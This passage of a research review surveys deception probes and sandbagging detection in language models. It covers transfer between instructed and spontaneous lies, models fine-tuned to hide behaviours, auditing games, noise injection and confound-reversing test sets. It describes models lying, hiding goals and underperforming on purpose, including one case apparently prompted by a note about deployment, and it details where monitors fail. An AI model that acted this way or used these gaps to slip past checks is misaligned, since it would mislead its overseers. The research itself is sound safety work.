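*Telling FIBS* provides a counterexample, because its probes were trained mostly on text by other models or people but still worked on text the monitored models wrote themselves. The training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and at least 97% of them were written by others, whichever model the probe monitors. Most of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, followed by a true or false answer. In one test, an agent secretly carried out a second task alongside the user's, and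 the probes ranked its suspicious steps above innocent ones with an AUROC of up to 0.987.

The variety of training sources may not be the whole reason. When the researchers kept the number of training examples at 15,000 and changed only the number of sources, average AUROC changed by at most 0.015. Adding examples helped more reliably. This test also doesn't cover lies a model chooses to tell, because the system prompt gave the agent its secret task.

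### Incentives in place of instructions

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* makes the most direct comparison, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, which the user then asked about. In the instructed setting, the prompt also included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and a judge model classified the responses as honest answers, fabrications or omissions.

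Probes transferred between spontaneous and instructed lies in both directions, but better from spontaneous to instructed. A probe trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones, higher than its 0.981 on new spontaneous lies. The best probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones. It did much worse when it also had to classify the type of deception, correctly identifying 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. It correctly labelled more than 99% of honest responses as honest.

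The study suggests that spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the obvious ones, or that the judge's noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting. A simpler possibility is the confound that also affects instruction pairs. A probe trained on instructed lies can learn to recognise the instruction, which is missing from the spontaneous prompts. A probe trained on spontaneous lies has no instruction to learn from, so it must use something about the response.

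The activations just before the response begins fit this account. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies at that point had an AUROC of only 0.60, and the directions for instructed and spontaneous lies were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Over the response, the cosines were 0.52 and 0.44, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The directions therefore overlap substantially while the model is lying but very little beforehand, when only the instructed model has been told to lie.

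Steering reversed the asymmetry. The study added each setting's direction to the model's activations while it answered, and the judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication or omission. On spontaneous prompts, the instructed direction raised the average score from 6 to 85, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the fabricated answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random ones. These percentages are rough because few answers were fabricated without steering. The best steering directions also came from the end of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous lies. A direction that makes the model lie when added therefore need not be present when the model lies unprompted.

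These results would favour probes trained on instructions, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Some of their deceptive DolusChat responses came from prompts with no instruction to deceive. For these prompts, they measured how often the detector scored the deceptive response above the truthful one.

| Model | Detector's training text | Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|---|
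| Llama 8B | The model's own | 0.90–1.00 | 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | Other authors' | 0.90–1.00 | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B | The model's own | 0.90–1.00 | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | Other authors' | 0.90–1.00 | 0.53 |

At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's. The overall AUROCs were still high, at 0.94 and 0.98, because spontaneous lies made up only 9% and 4% of the deceptive test responses.

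Hollinsworth and colleagues think the missed lies are too subtle to be strong evidence against the detector. In one, a logistics AI reports to a religious leader on the safety of donated shipments, after an audit found that explosives had passed its checks. The "deceptive" response mentions the explosives in nearly the same words as the "truthful" one, which also claims at first that every shipment arrived without incident. Few readers would confidently say which is the lie, and the detector scored the two responses within 0.01 of each other.

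But ambiguous labels probably can't fully explain the low scores. Suppose the detector is perfect on real lies and guesses whenever the two responses are equally honest. It would then score 0.53 only if 94% of the pairs contained no real lie. A score of 0.72 requires 56%, which is easier to believe. The asymmetries study used clearer cases, filtered by a judge, and this may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. If so, instruction-trained probes can catch blatant spontaneous lies but not evasive ones.

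*Telling FIBS* includes a rarer kind of lie, one that neither the prompt nor the experimenters produced. Models developed in China often repeat false official positions on politically sensitive questions. On 90 such questions, all four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. The test was easier because it used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly false or clearly true. The probes might also be detecting official phrasing rather than dishonesty, and the judge's ratings don't show whether the model believes its false answers.

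### Models trained to lie

Fine-tuning can make a model lie without any instruction in the conversation. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it or may say it by reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of publicly available models trained to hide something. For three families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. For three others, there was some evidence of belief, but a learned reflex could also explain it.

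Gender-Secret had the best evidence, so Cooney and colleagues tested it further with questions that make the user's gender relevant without asking about it. One asks for a translation of "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. An earlier model, trained to treat users as women, assumed they were men 23% of the time. The version in Liars' Bench, trained to treat users as men, assumed they were men 49% of the time.

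Many of these models are built on Llama-3.3-70B, which is also unreliable when describing itself. Before any such training, it falsely admitted to hidden goals or behaviours on 4 of 22 questions. In another test, it admitted to four traits it didn't have on 17.5–20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Earlier results on such models are therefore hard to interpret. A detector that classifies a false denial as honest may be correct, because the model may not believe what it is denying, while one that flags the denial may have picked up a trained habit. This problem affects the two Liars' Bench datasets that use fine-tuned models, especially Soft-Trigger, whose models may only have learned to respond to a family of related phrases.

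Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and how to deny it. They collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, had another model tidy them up, and trained on the result with the prompt removed. The trained models discuss the behaviour in their private reasoning and deny it in their answers. They kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed its belief. On the implicit gender questions, the trained models acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen and 78% with the newer one. A perfect score isn't expected, since many of the questions have good answers that avoid gender.

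They compared three detectors on these models and on ordinary prompted lies: the instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, their own "Did you lie?" probe, and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
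| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe is almost useless at its threshold, but it still scores trained lies above honest answers three times out of four. Much of its apparent drop in performance therefore comes from a shift in scores. A judge that could read the private reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were evident from that reasoning.

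A control experiment shows that fine-tuning does not explain every detector's failure. Cooney and colleagues gave a Qwen model without the fine-tuning the original Gender-Secret system prompt, so that it told the same lies on instruction. The instruction-pair probe did no better than on the fine-tuned model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it evidently fails on this style of lie whether the model is instructed or trained to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so fine-tuning does seem to be responsible for its failure on the fine-tuned model.

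Even these models do not quite choose to lie. Their training data came from a model following a system prompt, and Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the result may still resemble prompted behaviour. Lies that emerge in other ways, such as because training happened to reward them, could look different inside the model.

### A different signal or wrong labels

A detector trained on instructed lies may fail on other lies because the model represents the two kinds differently, or because some of the statements labelled as lies are not lies. Performance did not recover when researchers verified the model's beliefs, which counts against mislabelling as the whole explanation, at least for the "Did you lie?" probe.

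Labelling errors can explain part of a probe's shortfall on harm-pressure choices, but not chance-level performance. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for Llama-3.3-70B's harm-pressure choice set. It disputed 34% of the answers behind the "lie" labels and 13% of those behind the "honest" ones. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would flag 66% of the labelled lies and 13% of the labelled honest answers, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.66 − 0.13)/2, or about 0.77. Goyal and colleagues' probe scored 0.49 on the same kind of lie. The true ceiling is probably higher than 0.77, because a mistake in the answer key doesn't always make the label wrong. A model that consistently gives one answer but switches under pressure contradicts its own belief, whether or not that belief is correct.

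Even if the lies a model chooses produce a different signal, probes may still be able to detect it. *Telling FIBS* retested seven of Cooney and colleagues' trained models, and its most elaborate probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The comparison is uneven, since the two evaluations used different questions and honest examples, and the newer probe had access to the model's private reasoning, which mentions the hidden goal. With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, its median on the seven models was still 0.90. Simpler probes trained on the same data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, so about half of the improvement, or possibly all of it, came from the probe's design. The activations therefore contain a usable signal that the earlier probe mostly missed. But at a false-alarm rate of 2%, the newer probe caught between 5% and 50%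 of the lies, depending on the model.

The same researchers built an eighth model to check that the probe wasn't responding only to the wording of a denial. When this model is told that the user is an enterprise customer, it steers them towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. When it is told that the user is on the free tier, it behaves normally, so the same denial is true. The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free-tier ones, at a threshold set for 2% false alarms. This is strong evidence that the probe uses the model's internal state. That state could be awareness of lying, but it could also indicate that the question touches on a goal currently active in the model, whether or not the model believes it is concealing that goal.

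The model trained to fail at English-language maths was the hardest case. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63, and a separate tool that answers questions about a model's activations also did worst on it. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal before any maths has come up in the conversation. When the researchers put a deliberately failed maths problem earlier in the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits with the original denials being sincere, but the failed problem also contradicts the denial, and the probe was trained on lies that contradict earlier text. We therefore can't tell whether AUROC rose because the model now believed it had the goal or because its denials now resembled the probe's training data.

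## Sandbagging

When a model that deliberately fails at maths denies having a hidden goal, a detector can check that claim. When the same model gets a sum wrong, it makes no claim about its ability, and a model that plays a losing move in a board game makes no claim of any kind. A probe that has learned only what false statements have in common should therefore miss much of this behaviour, while one that has learned something broader, such as an intention to mislead, might still catch it. Deliberate failure also looks just like an honest mistake, and *Propensities Please* (2026) adds that sandbagging has to be measured against the model's own capability, which may be unknown.

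One way psychologists test for faked impairments is with multiple-choice questions. As *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains, someone who knows nothing scores at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. With four options per question, a guesser averages 25 out of 100, and fewer than one guesser in a thousand would score 10 or less. But the small language models in that study favoured certain answer positions when told to underperform, instead of avoiding the right answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%.

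A model that answers multiple-choice questions by picking a favourite letter need not work out the right answer, so it may not be withholding anything on a given question. A detector of withheld knowledge would then be correct not to flag the answer, even though the dataset labels it as sandbagging. A probe trained on such answers could also distinguish them from other answers just by recognising the letter.

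### Probes trained on other deception

Several of the probe studies described earlier included a sandbagging test, with very different results. Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally scored above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging. The probe that Natarajan and colleagues built from the same instruction pair scored close to chance. Yoo and Skapars, in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, scored slightly above chance with role-play data.

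| Study | Model | Training | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama, 70B | Standard instruction pair | Above 0.96 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma, 9B | Standard instruction pair | 0.518 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma, 9B | Best-matched instruction pair | 0.657 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama, 8B | Role-play | 0.606 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama, 8B | Role-play, components picked by a language model | 0.662 |
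| Yoo and Skapars | Llama, 8B | Role-play, components picked using sandbagging labels | 0.832 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama, 8B | Sandbagging itself | 0.869 |

The 0.657 came from a probe aimed at concealment, which makes sense for this behaviour, but Natarajan and colleagues picked it after seeing the results. Their test had 74 honest answers and 127 sandbagged ones, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.518 and independent errors, the best would still reach about 0.59 on average. Luck could therefore account for part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

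Model size may explain the gap between 0.518 and 0.96, since those two probes used the same instruction pair, but a larger model doesn't guarantee transfer. Ying and colleagues also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and they describe transfer from factual claims to their role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging tests as selective. The smaller models' activations do contain a usable difference between honest and sandbagged answers, as the 0.869 shows. If size matters, it may be because larger models represent sandbagging and other deception more alike, or because they sandbag differently, perhaps by identifying the right answer and avoiding it where a small model just picks a letter.

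The training contrast also affects detector performance. Changing only the instruction pair shifted Gemma's AUROC by 0.14, and changing only the components shifted Llama's by 0.23, although finding the best components required sandbagging labels. Without those labels, the components the language model chose closed only 25% of the gap between AUROCs of 0.606 and 0.832.

When Yoo and Skapars instead used the components that a sandbagging probe weighted most heavily, the role-play probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. So some features separate the classes in both datasets, but in opposite directions.

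The details of the test may matter as much as model size or training. In the independent replication described earlier, role-play probes ranked sandbagging answers backwards, but Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 with role-play probes in a model of similar size. Something else must explain the difference, such as the layer, which examples were kept, or who wrote the answers.

These studies can't settle which explanation is right, because they differ in model size, test answers and probe design. Natarajan and colleagues did not include sandbagging in their tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The missing experiment would train several sizes of the same model in the same way and test each on its own answers, with evidence that the model knew the right answer to every question.

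### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested detection under more realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included reasoning problems, hard science questions, coding, tic-tac-toe and a hacking exercise in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden "flag". Two models, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organisers prove that the models had the hidden ability, but the detecting team didn't have the password. Their only reference was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model they knew was not sandbagging.

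In the first phase, the detecting team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts by hand and with AI agents, tried many prompts, and ran deception probes. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging on at least one task.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
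|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on the hacking exercise | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

For a classification to count as correct, the team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to a sandbagger or at most 50% to an innocent model, and they may have exaggerated their confidence to meet those limits. They classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, they named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Even their success with Oak was partly accidental, because they were most suspicious (92%) of its performance on reasoning problems where it was not sandbagging.

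Methods based on text did worst. One AI agent flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as suspicious because it was "almost exactly 50%". Yew was the innocent reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team found its mistakes suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. Changing the prompt was no more informative. Innocent models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes in response to irrelevant text, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

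The deception probes were more promising. The team trained them on instruction pairs with short factual statements, and Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many of the tasks. The scores fell when the organisers later supplied the password. The difference remained after Taylor and colleagues controlled for whether each answer was correct, so the probe was not merely detecting mistakes. This is some of the best evidence that a signal learned from simple instructed deception can carry over to sandbagging. However, it comes from only one model, and on tic-tac-toe the probe tended to give higher scores to games Cedar played correctly than to games it deliberately played badly.

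The same method failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. The probe had already failed a simpler check, in which the team told Oak to sandbag and its scores did not rise as its performance fell, so the team rightly ignored the probe. The problem may therefore lie in how the probe worked on Oak, and not in the use of a hacking exercise, which a model can fail without saying anything false.

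Probes also raised false alarms on models that were not sandbagging. Baobab often uses double negatives and repeats the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probe. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when Taylor and colleagues later compared them with a larger and more varied set. The detecting team could see some of these problems but could not correct for them. They ended up relying little on the probes, including on Cedar, where the probes were right.

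After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried probes trained on transcripts of the small reference model sandbagging under instruction. These were about as useful as the deception probes. They scored Cedar higher than the reference model on the hacking exercise and tic-tac-toe, where a model can fail without saying anything false, but not on the reasoning problems, and they also missed Oak. Training on sandbagging was evidently not enough for reliable detection when the examples came from another model that had been told to underperform.

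### When the reference data are not innocent

Maple's false alarm came from a reference set that was too narrow. A reference set that contains misbehaviour causes the opposite error. Suppose a detector gives a model a score of 1 when it is honest and 3 when it is sandbagging. An auditor subtracts the model's score on ordinary chats from its score on a test. If the model sandbags only on the test, the difference is 2. If it also sandbags in the ordinary chats, the difference is 0, and the auditor misses the sandbagging.

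Contaminated training data cause a similar problem. If many of the examples labelled honest contain the same deception as those labelled deceptive, the probe can't use the deception to tell the two classes apart and will rely on some other difference, such as the wording of the prompt. Taylor and colleagues therefore trained their sandbagging probes on transcripts from a model they trusted, because they had no data on which they could be sure that the suspect models were not sandbagging.

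Auditors face a trade-off when choosing reference data. Conversations that look nothing like a test are less likely to contain sandbagging, but a difference in scores may then reflect only the difference in format. Data that closely resemble the test avoid that problem, but a sandbagging model is most likely to underperform on them.

### Training the model to show its ability

In phase two, the detecting team fine-tuned every model except Yew on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then measured how much each model improved on the same task. Cedar improved a great deal, roughly in proportion to how much ability it had been hiding on each task, and always performed better than it had with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Yew, or on the hacking exercise with any model. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training raised Oak's score on the hacking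 exercise by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 for the password. Training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on that score, so a model that has stopped sandbagging on one task may still be sandbagging on another.

Improvement after training is an unreliable sign of sandbagging, because models that aren't sandbagging can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning problems. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always plays the same way and the model can copy the winning moves.

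Training is still useful for finding out what a model can do, which is why Taylor and colleagues favour it over detection for now. An evaluator who trains every model before a dangerous-capability test needs only the higher score. False alarms don't matter, because the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the model had underperformed deliberately or had innocently failed to use an ability.

The recommendation has limits. Fine-tuning might restore a password-locked ability more easily than one that a model hides strategically. A capable model could also perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. Open-ended research tasks may have no correct solution to train on. The whole exercise, including an easier practice round, used ten models and one detecting team, so it can't give reliable error rates for any of these methods.

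### Adding noise to the weights

A quite different test doesn't look for deception in the activations at all. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to a model's weights and measured whether it did better. Random damage should rarely help a model that is already doing its best. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability. They tried 100 noise levels with five random draws and calculated

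φ = m / b

where b is the model's accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy at any noise level. They then took the highest φ from the five draws.

φ ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models doing their best and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models, which were either instructed to underperform or password-locked. The largest values are less dramatic than they look, because a modest gain can multiply the score of a model that starts with almost no right answers. Tice and colleagues also trained a small classifier on φ and tested it on one held-out model at a time, which is a leave-one-domain-out test with models as the domains. The classifier was 96.2% accurate.

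In another test, Mistral Large was not told to underperform. It was asked to do its best at maths, but came across a developer's note saying that a model that did too well would not be deployed. Its accuracy on 30 problems was 66.6%, while two noisy versions got all 30 right. The original model discussed the note in its written reasoning, but those two versions never mentioned the incentive. The noise may have disrupted a plan to underperform, or it may just have made the model overlook the note.

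Later results are much less consistent. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to Cedar and Oak, φ averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, compared with about 2 for models that had been told to sandbag. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that had been told to underperform. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on general knowledge, hazardous knowledge and school science.

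| Model | General | Hazardous | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +29.2 | +18.7 | +57.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +24.2 | +10.2 | +23.8 |
| Mistral-24B | +8.8 | +8.3 | +29.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.4 | −6.4 | +5.8 |

GPT-OSS-20B did have hidden ability to recover, since fine-tuning on correct answers raised its general-knowledge score by 15 points. Noise also recovered little from two password-locked Mistral models. Their accuracy was about 16%, while putting five solved examples in the prompt raised it above 50%. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Niyigaba and colleagues report the average over five trials and Tice and colleagues report the best. An auditor needs only one noisy version of a model that does much better, so averages understate how useful the method is for detection. Even so, an auditor can't treat a lack of improvement as evidence that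 a model isn't sandbagging.

Noise injection doesn't need labelled examples of lying, so it can't inherit a confound from a deception dataset. But it only works if noise disrupts the underperformance more easily than the underlying ability, and that seems to depend on the model and on how it came to sandbag.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made a much more precise change. They took the direction v, of length 1, that runs from a model's average activation when sandbagging to its average when honest, and edited each activation h to

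h′ = h + (t − h · v) v

where t is the honest average's position along v. This changes one coordinate and leaves everything else alone. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, an edit at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. On their account, the edit has to come after the last layer that writes the intention to sandbag and before the model settles on an answer. It failed at every layer in models with a fourth kind of training, which altered the activations across many layers at once.

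In these models, sandbagging often works through a single direction that affects the answer, which has not been shown for most deception probes. But Tan and colleagues calculated v separately for each model and each way of producing the behaviour, so their result does not establish that they all share one direction. Finding v also requires examples of the model answering honestly, which the auditors of Cedar and Oak could not be sure they had.

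## Tests that tell the two kinds of signal apart

A detector can score well on an unfamiliar task because lying produces the same signal there, or because a confound from its training data is also present. Testing on a held-out domain can't separate these explanations if every domain shares the confound. Researchers instead need examples that contain either lying or the confound, but not both, and two studies from late 2026 built several kinds.

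### Flat-earthers and phlogiston chemists

von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B and two of Google's Gemma models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the relevant fact, such as a flat-earther, a Party member from Orwell's *1984* or a phlogiston chemist. The prompts could describe a character but not say how to answer or what the character believed about the facts in question. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the characters' false answers count as lies.

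Most published probes did well on Llama's answers. The instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ranked true answers as more honest than false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But every true answer came with the assistant's prompt and every false one with a character's prompt, so a probe could have reached an AUROC of 1 just by distinguishing the assistant's prompt from a character's.

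von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers under the same character's prompt, as though the model had written both there. The flat-earther now either denies that the Earth is round or affirms it in the assistant's words. The prompt no longer gives the answer away, and the instruction-pair probe fell to 0.438.

The score may have dropped because the true answers were now text the model was unlikely to write. As a check, the researchers also placed both answers under the assistant's prompt, where the false answers are the unlikely ones. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.819 there, so unlikely text alone doesn't explain the drop. It seems to matter which of the two answers fits the prompt.

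The shared prompt rules out a detector that responds only to the system prompt, but the answers still differ in style. On whether the Moon landing was staged, the assistant cites evidence and expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist calls the fakery obvious. The test also doesn't show why a probe fails, because a true answer in a flat-earther's conversation is unlikely, disobeys the prompt and contradicts the character's beliefs, all at once.

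### Truth against likelihood, belief and obedience

To separate these explanations, von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets, each with truth running against one possible confound:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and most of the earlier answers were wrong. By the 17th question, the wrong answer is more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
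- **Compliance.** The prompt demands the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are (13) and [11]. Other examples demand round brackets, so a preference for one kind of bracket doesn't help.

A probe that tracks truth should score near 1 on all three, and one that tracks the confound should score near 0. The table shows four of the probes.

| Probe | Model | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
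|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair | Llama 3.3 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Trained on DolusChat | Llama 3.3 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Did you lie?" | Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance set, the instruction-pair probe scored an obedient wrong answer as more honest than a disobedient right one 83% of the time. Its training data may be partly responsible, because the training statements are true and so obey the instruction to be honest and disobey the instruction to be dishonest. This can't be the whole explanation, because the training data leaves out the last few tokens of each statement, which usually determine whether it is true.

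On Llama, all but one of the other published probes also scored below chance on compliance, and the exception ranked the ordinary persona answers backwards. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that compliance helps explain the failures under the shared prompt. The DolusChat probe complicates this explanation. It scored lowest of all on compliance but still reached 0.901 under the shared prompt, where the true answers also break instructions. Those answers break character, which may have little in common with breaking a formatting rule, as in the compliance test.

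### Passing three tests and failing a fourth

The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 was nearly perfect on all three sets but scored 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that other confounds probably remain undiscovered. A set built to reverse one confound can exclude only that confound, which researchers must first identify.

One candidate is the follow-up question, which a model playing a flat-earther may answer in character, saying that calling the Earth round was a lie. The Nora set is a weak test of this because its prompt states that the model need not express her view.

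Several known confounds acting together could also produce this result. Suppose that a probe adds 1 to an answer's honesty score if it is true and subtracts 1 if it is false, and that likelihood, persona belief and compliance each add or subtract 0.4. In a test set where one confound favours false answers and the other two are held equal, true answers score 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and false ones −0.6, so the ranking is perfect. Under the shared prompt, all three confounds favour false answers, so true answers score 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and false ones 0.2, which reverses the ranking. An AUROC near 1 doesn't show how small the gap between true and false answers was, so tests need to reverse the confounds together as well as one at a time.

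### Training on disobedient truths

The new probe's training data separates truth from two of these confounds. The data covers the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, and has three equal parts. In the first, the user asks for a fact and the model's turn contains a true or false statement, such as that Krasnodar is in Russia or in South Africa. The second contains negated versions of such statements. In the third, the system prompt requires the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, the system prompt says always to answer "No", the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" counts as honest. The honest answer in this part therefore breaks the instruction and is very unlikely. The probe is a logistic regression on activations at the marker that ends the model's turn.

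Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the probe's high scores on the confound sets are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contains no personas. The probe's average on them was at least 0.900 on all three models, though it did worse on some personas, mostly fictional characters. For the British wizard from the Harry Potter books, its AUROC was only 0.693 on Gemma 3 under the shared prompt.

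Most of the improvement on personas came from moving the probe to a different token, not from the new training data. Moving an older truth probe from the statement's last token to the end-of-turn marker raised its score under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Changing the chat format lowered the score slightly, to 0.885, and training on the disobedient answers then raised it to 0.975. Those answers made much more difference on compliance, where the score went from 0.105 to 1.000.

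Jayabahu shows the underlying problem in its purest form in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on those conversations gets exactly the same labels whichever of the two it is supposed to learn. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so for any set of scores

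AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In a Gemma model trained with reinforcement learning to deceive rivals, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the labels may not explain the whole difference. Because the prompt states the bit, this probe may also have detected a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

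Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe can create differences that look like changes in the model. Training a separate probe for each of 14 versions of the system prompt gave AUROCs on rival conversations ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, while using a single frozen probe for all of them gave a range of 0.875 to 1.000.

### One sentence, sometimes a lie

Even under a shared prompt, true and false answers use different words. Al Zami and colleagues removed that difference in *The Geometry of Lies*, using the set from Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The model knows only some of the answers, so the reply "I do not know the answer." can be a lie or honest. Llama 3.3 gave exactly this reply in 78 lies and 112 honest answers.

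One test started with the persona direction from Mahadik and Skapars and added ten roles. Four of these know something and deny it, and the other six are honest counterparts. A direction built from the new roles alone had an AUROC of 0.919 on the full set. At the benchmark's threshold, however, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know, so it was detecting denials. Flagging honest denials barely lowered its AUROC because only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials. A rule that flags every denial, without using any activations, has an AUROC of 0.916.

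On the identical sentences, the direction's AUROC fell to 0.712. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions on the same examples, and the middle 95% had AUROCs as high as 0.733, above the direction's own score. On the full set, the middle 95% reached 0.926. Random directions probably score this well because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, and differences between questions affect much of the activation vector. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore too low a baseline. On Llama's identical sentences, all three main persona directions scored within the random range.

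They built another direction to capture whether the model knows the answer. An AI assistant, Claude Opus, wrote 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. The researchers followed every question with the same scripted denials. The knowledge direction is

k = mean activation after answerable questions − mean activation after unanswerable questions

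scaled to length 1. The wording of the reply can't contribute, because it is the same on both sides, and the method needs no lies written by the model. The table gives AUROCs where lies and honest denials share their wording. For Gemma, only the opening sentence is the same.

| Model | Lies / honest denials | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
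| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction worked on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It did not work on Gemma, but there were too few lies for that result to be conclusive. The persona directions did little better than random, except on Mistral. An ordinary instruction-pair probe scored 0.779 on Llama's identical sentences, which was not statistically distinguishable from the knowledge direction's score.

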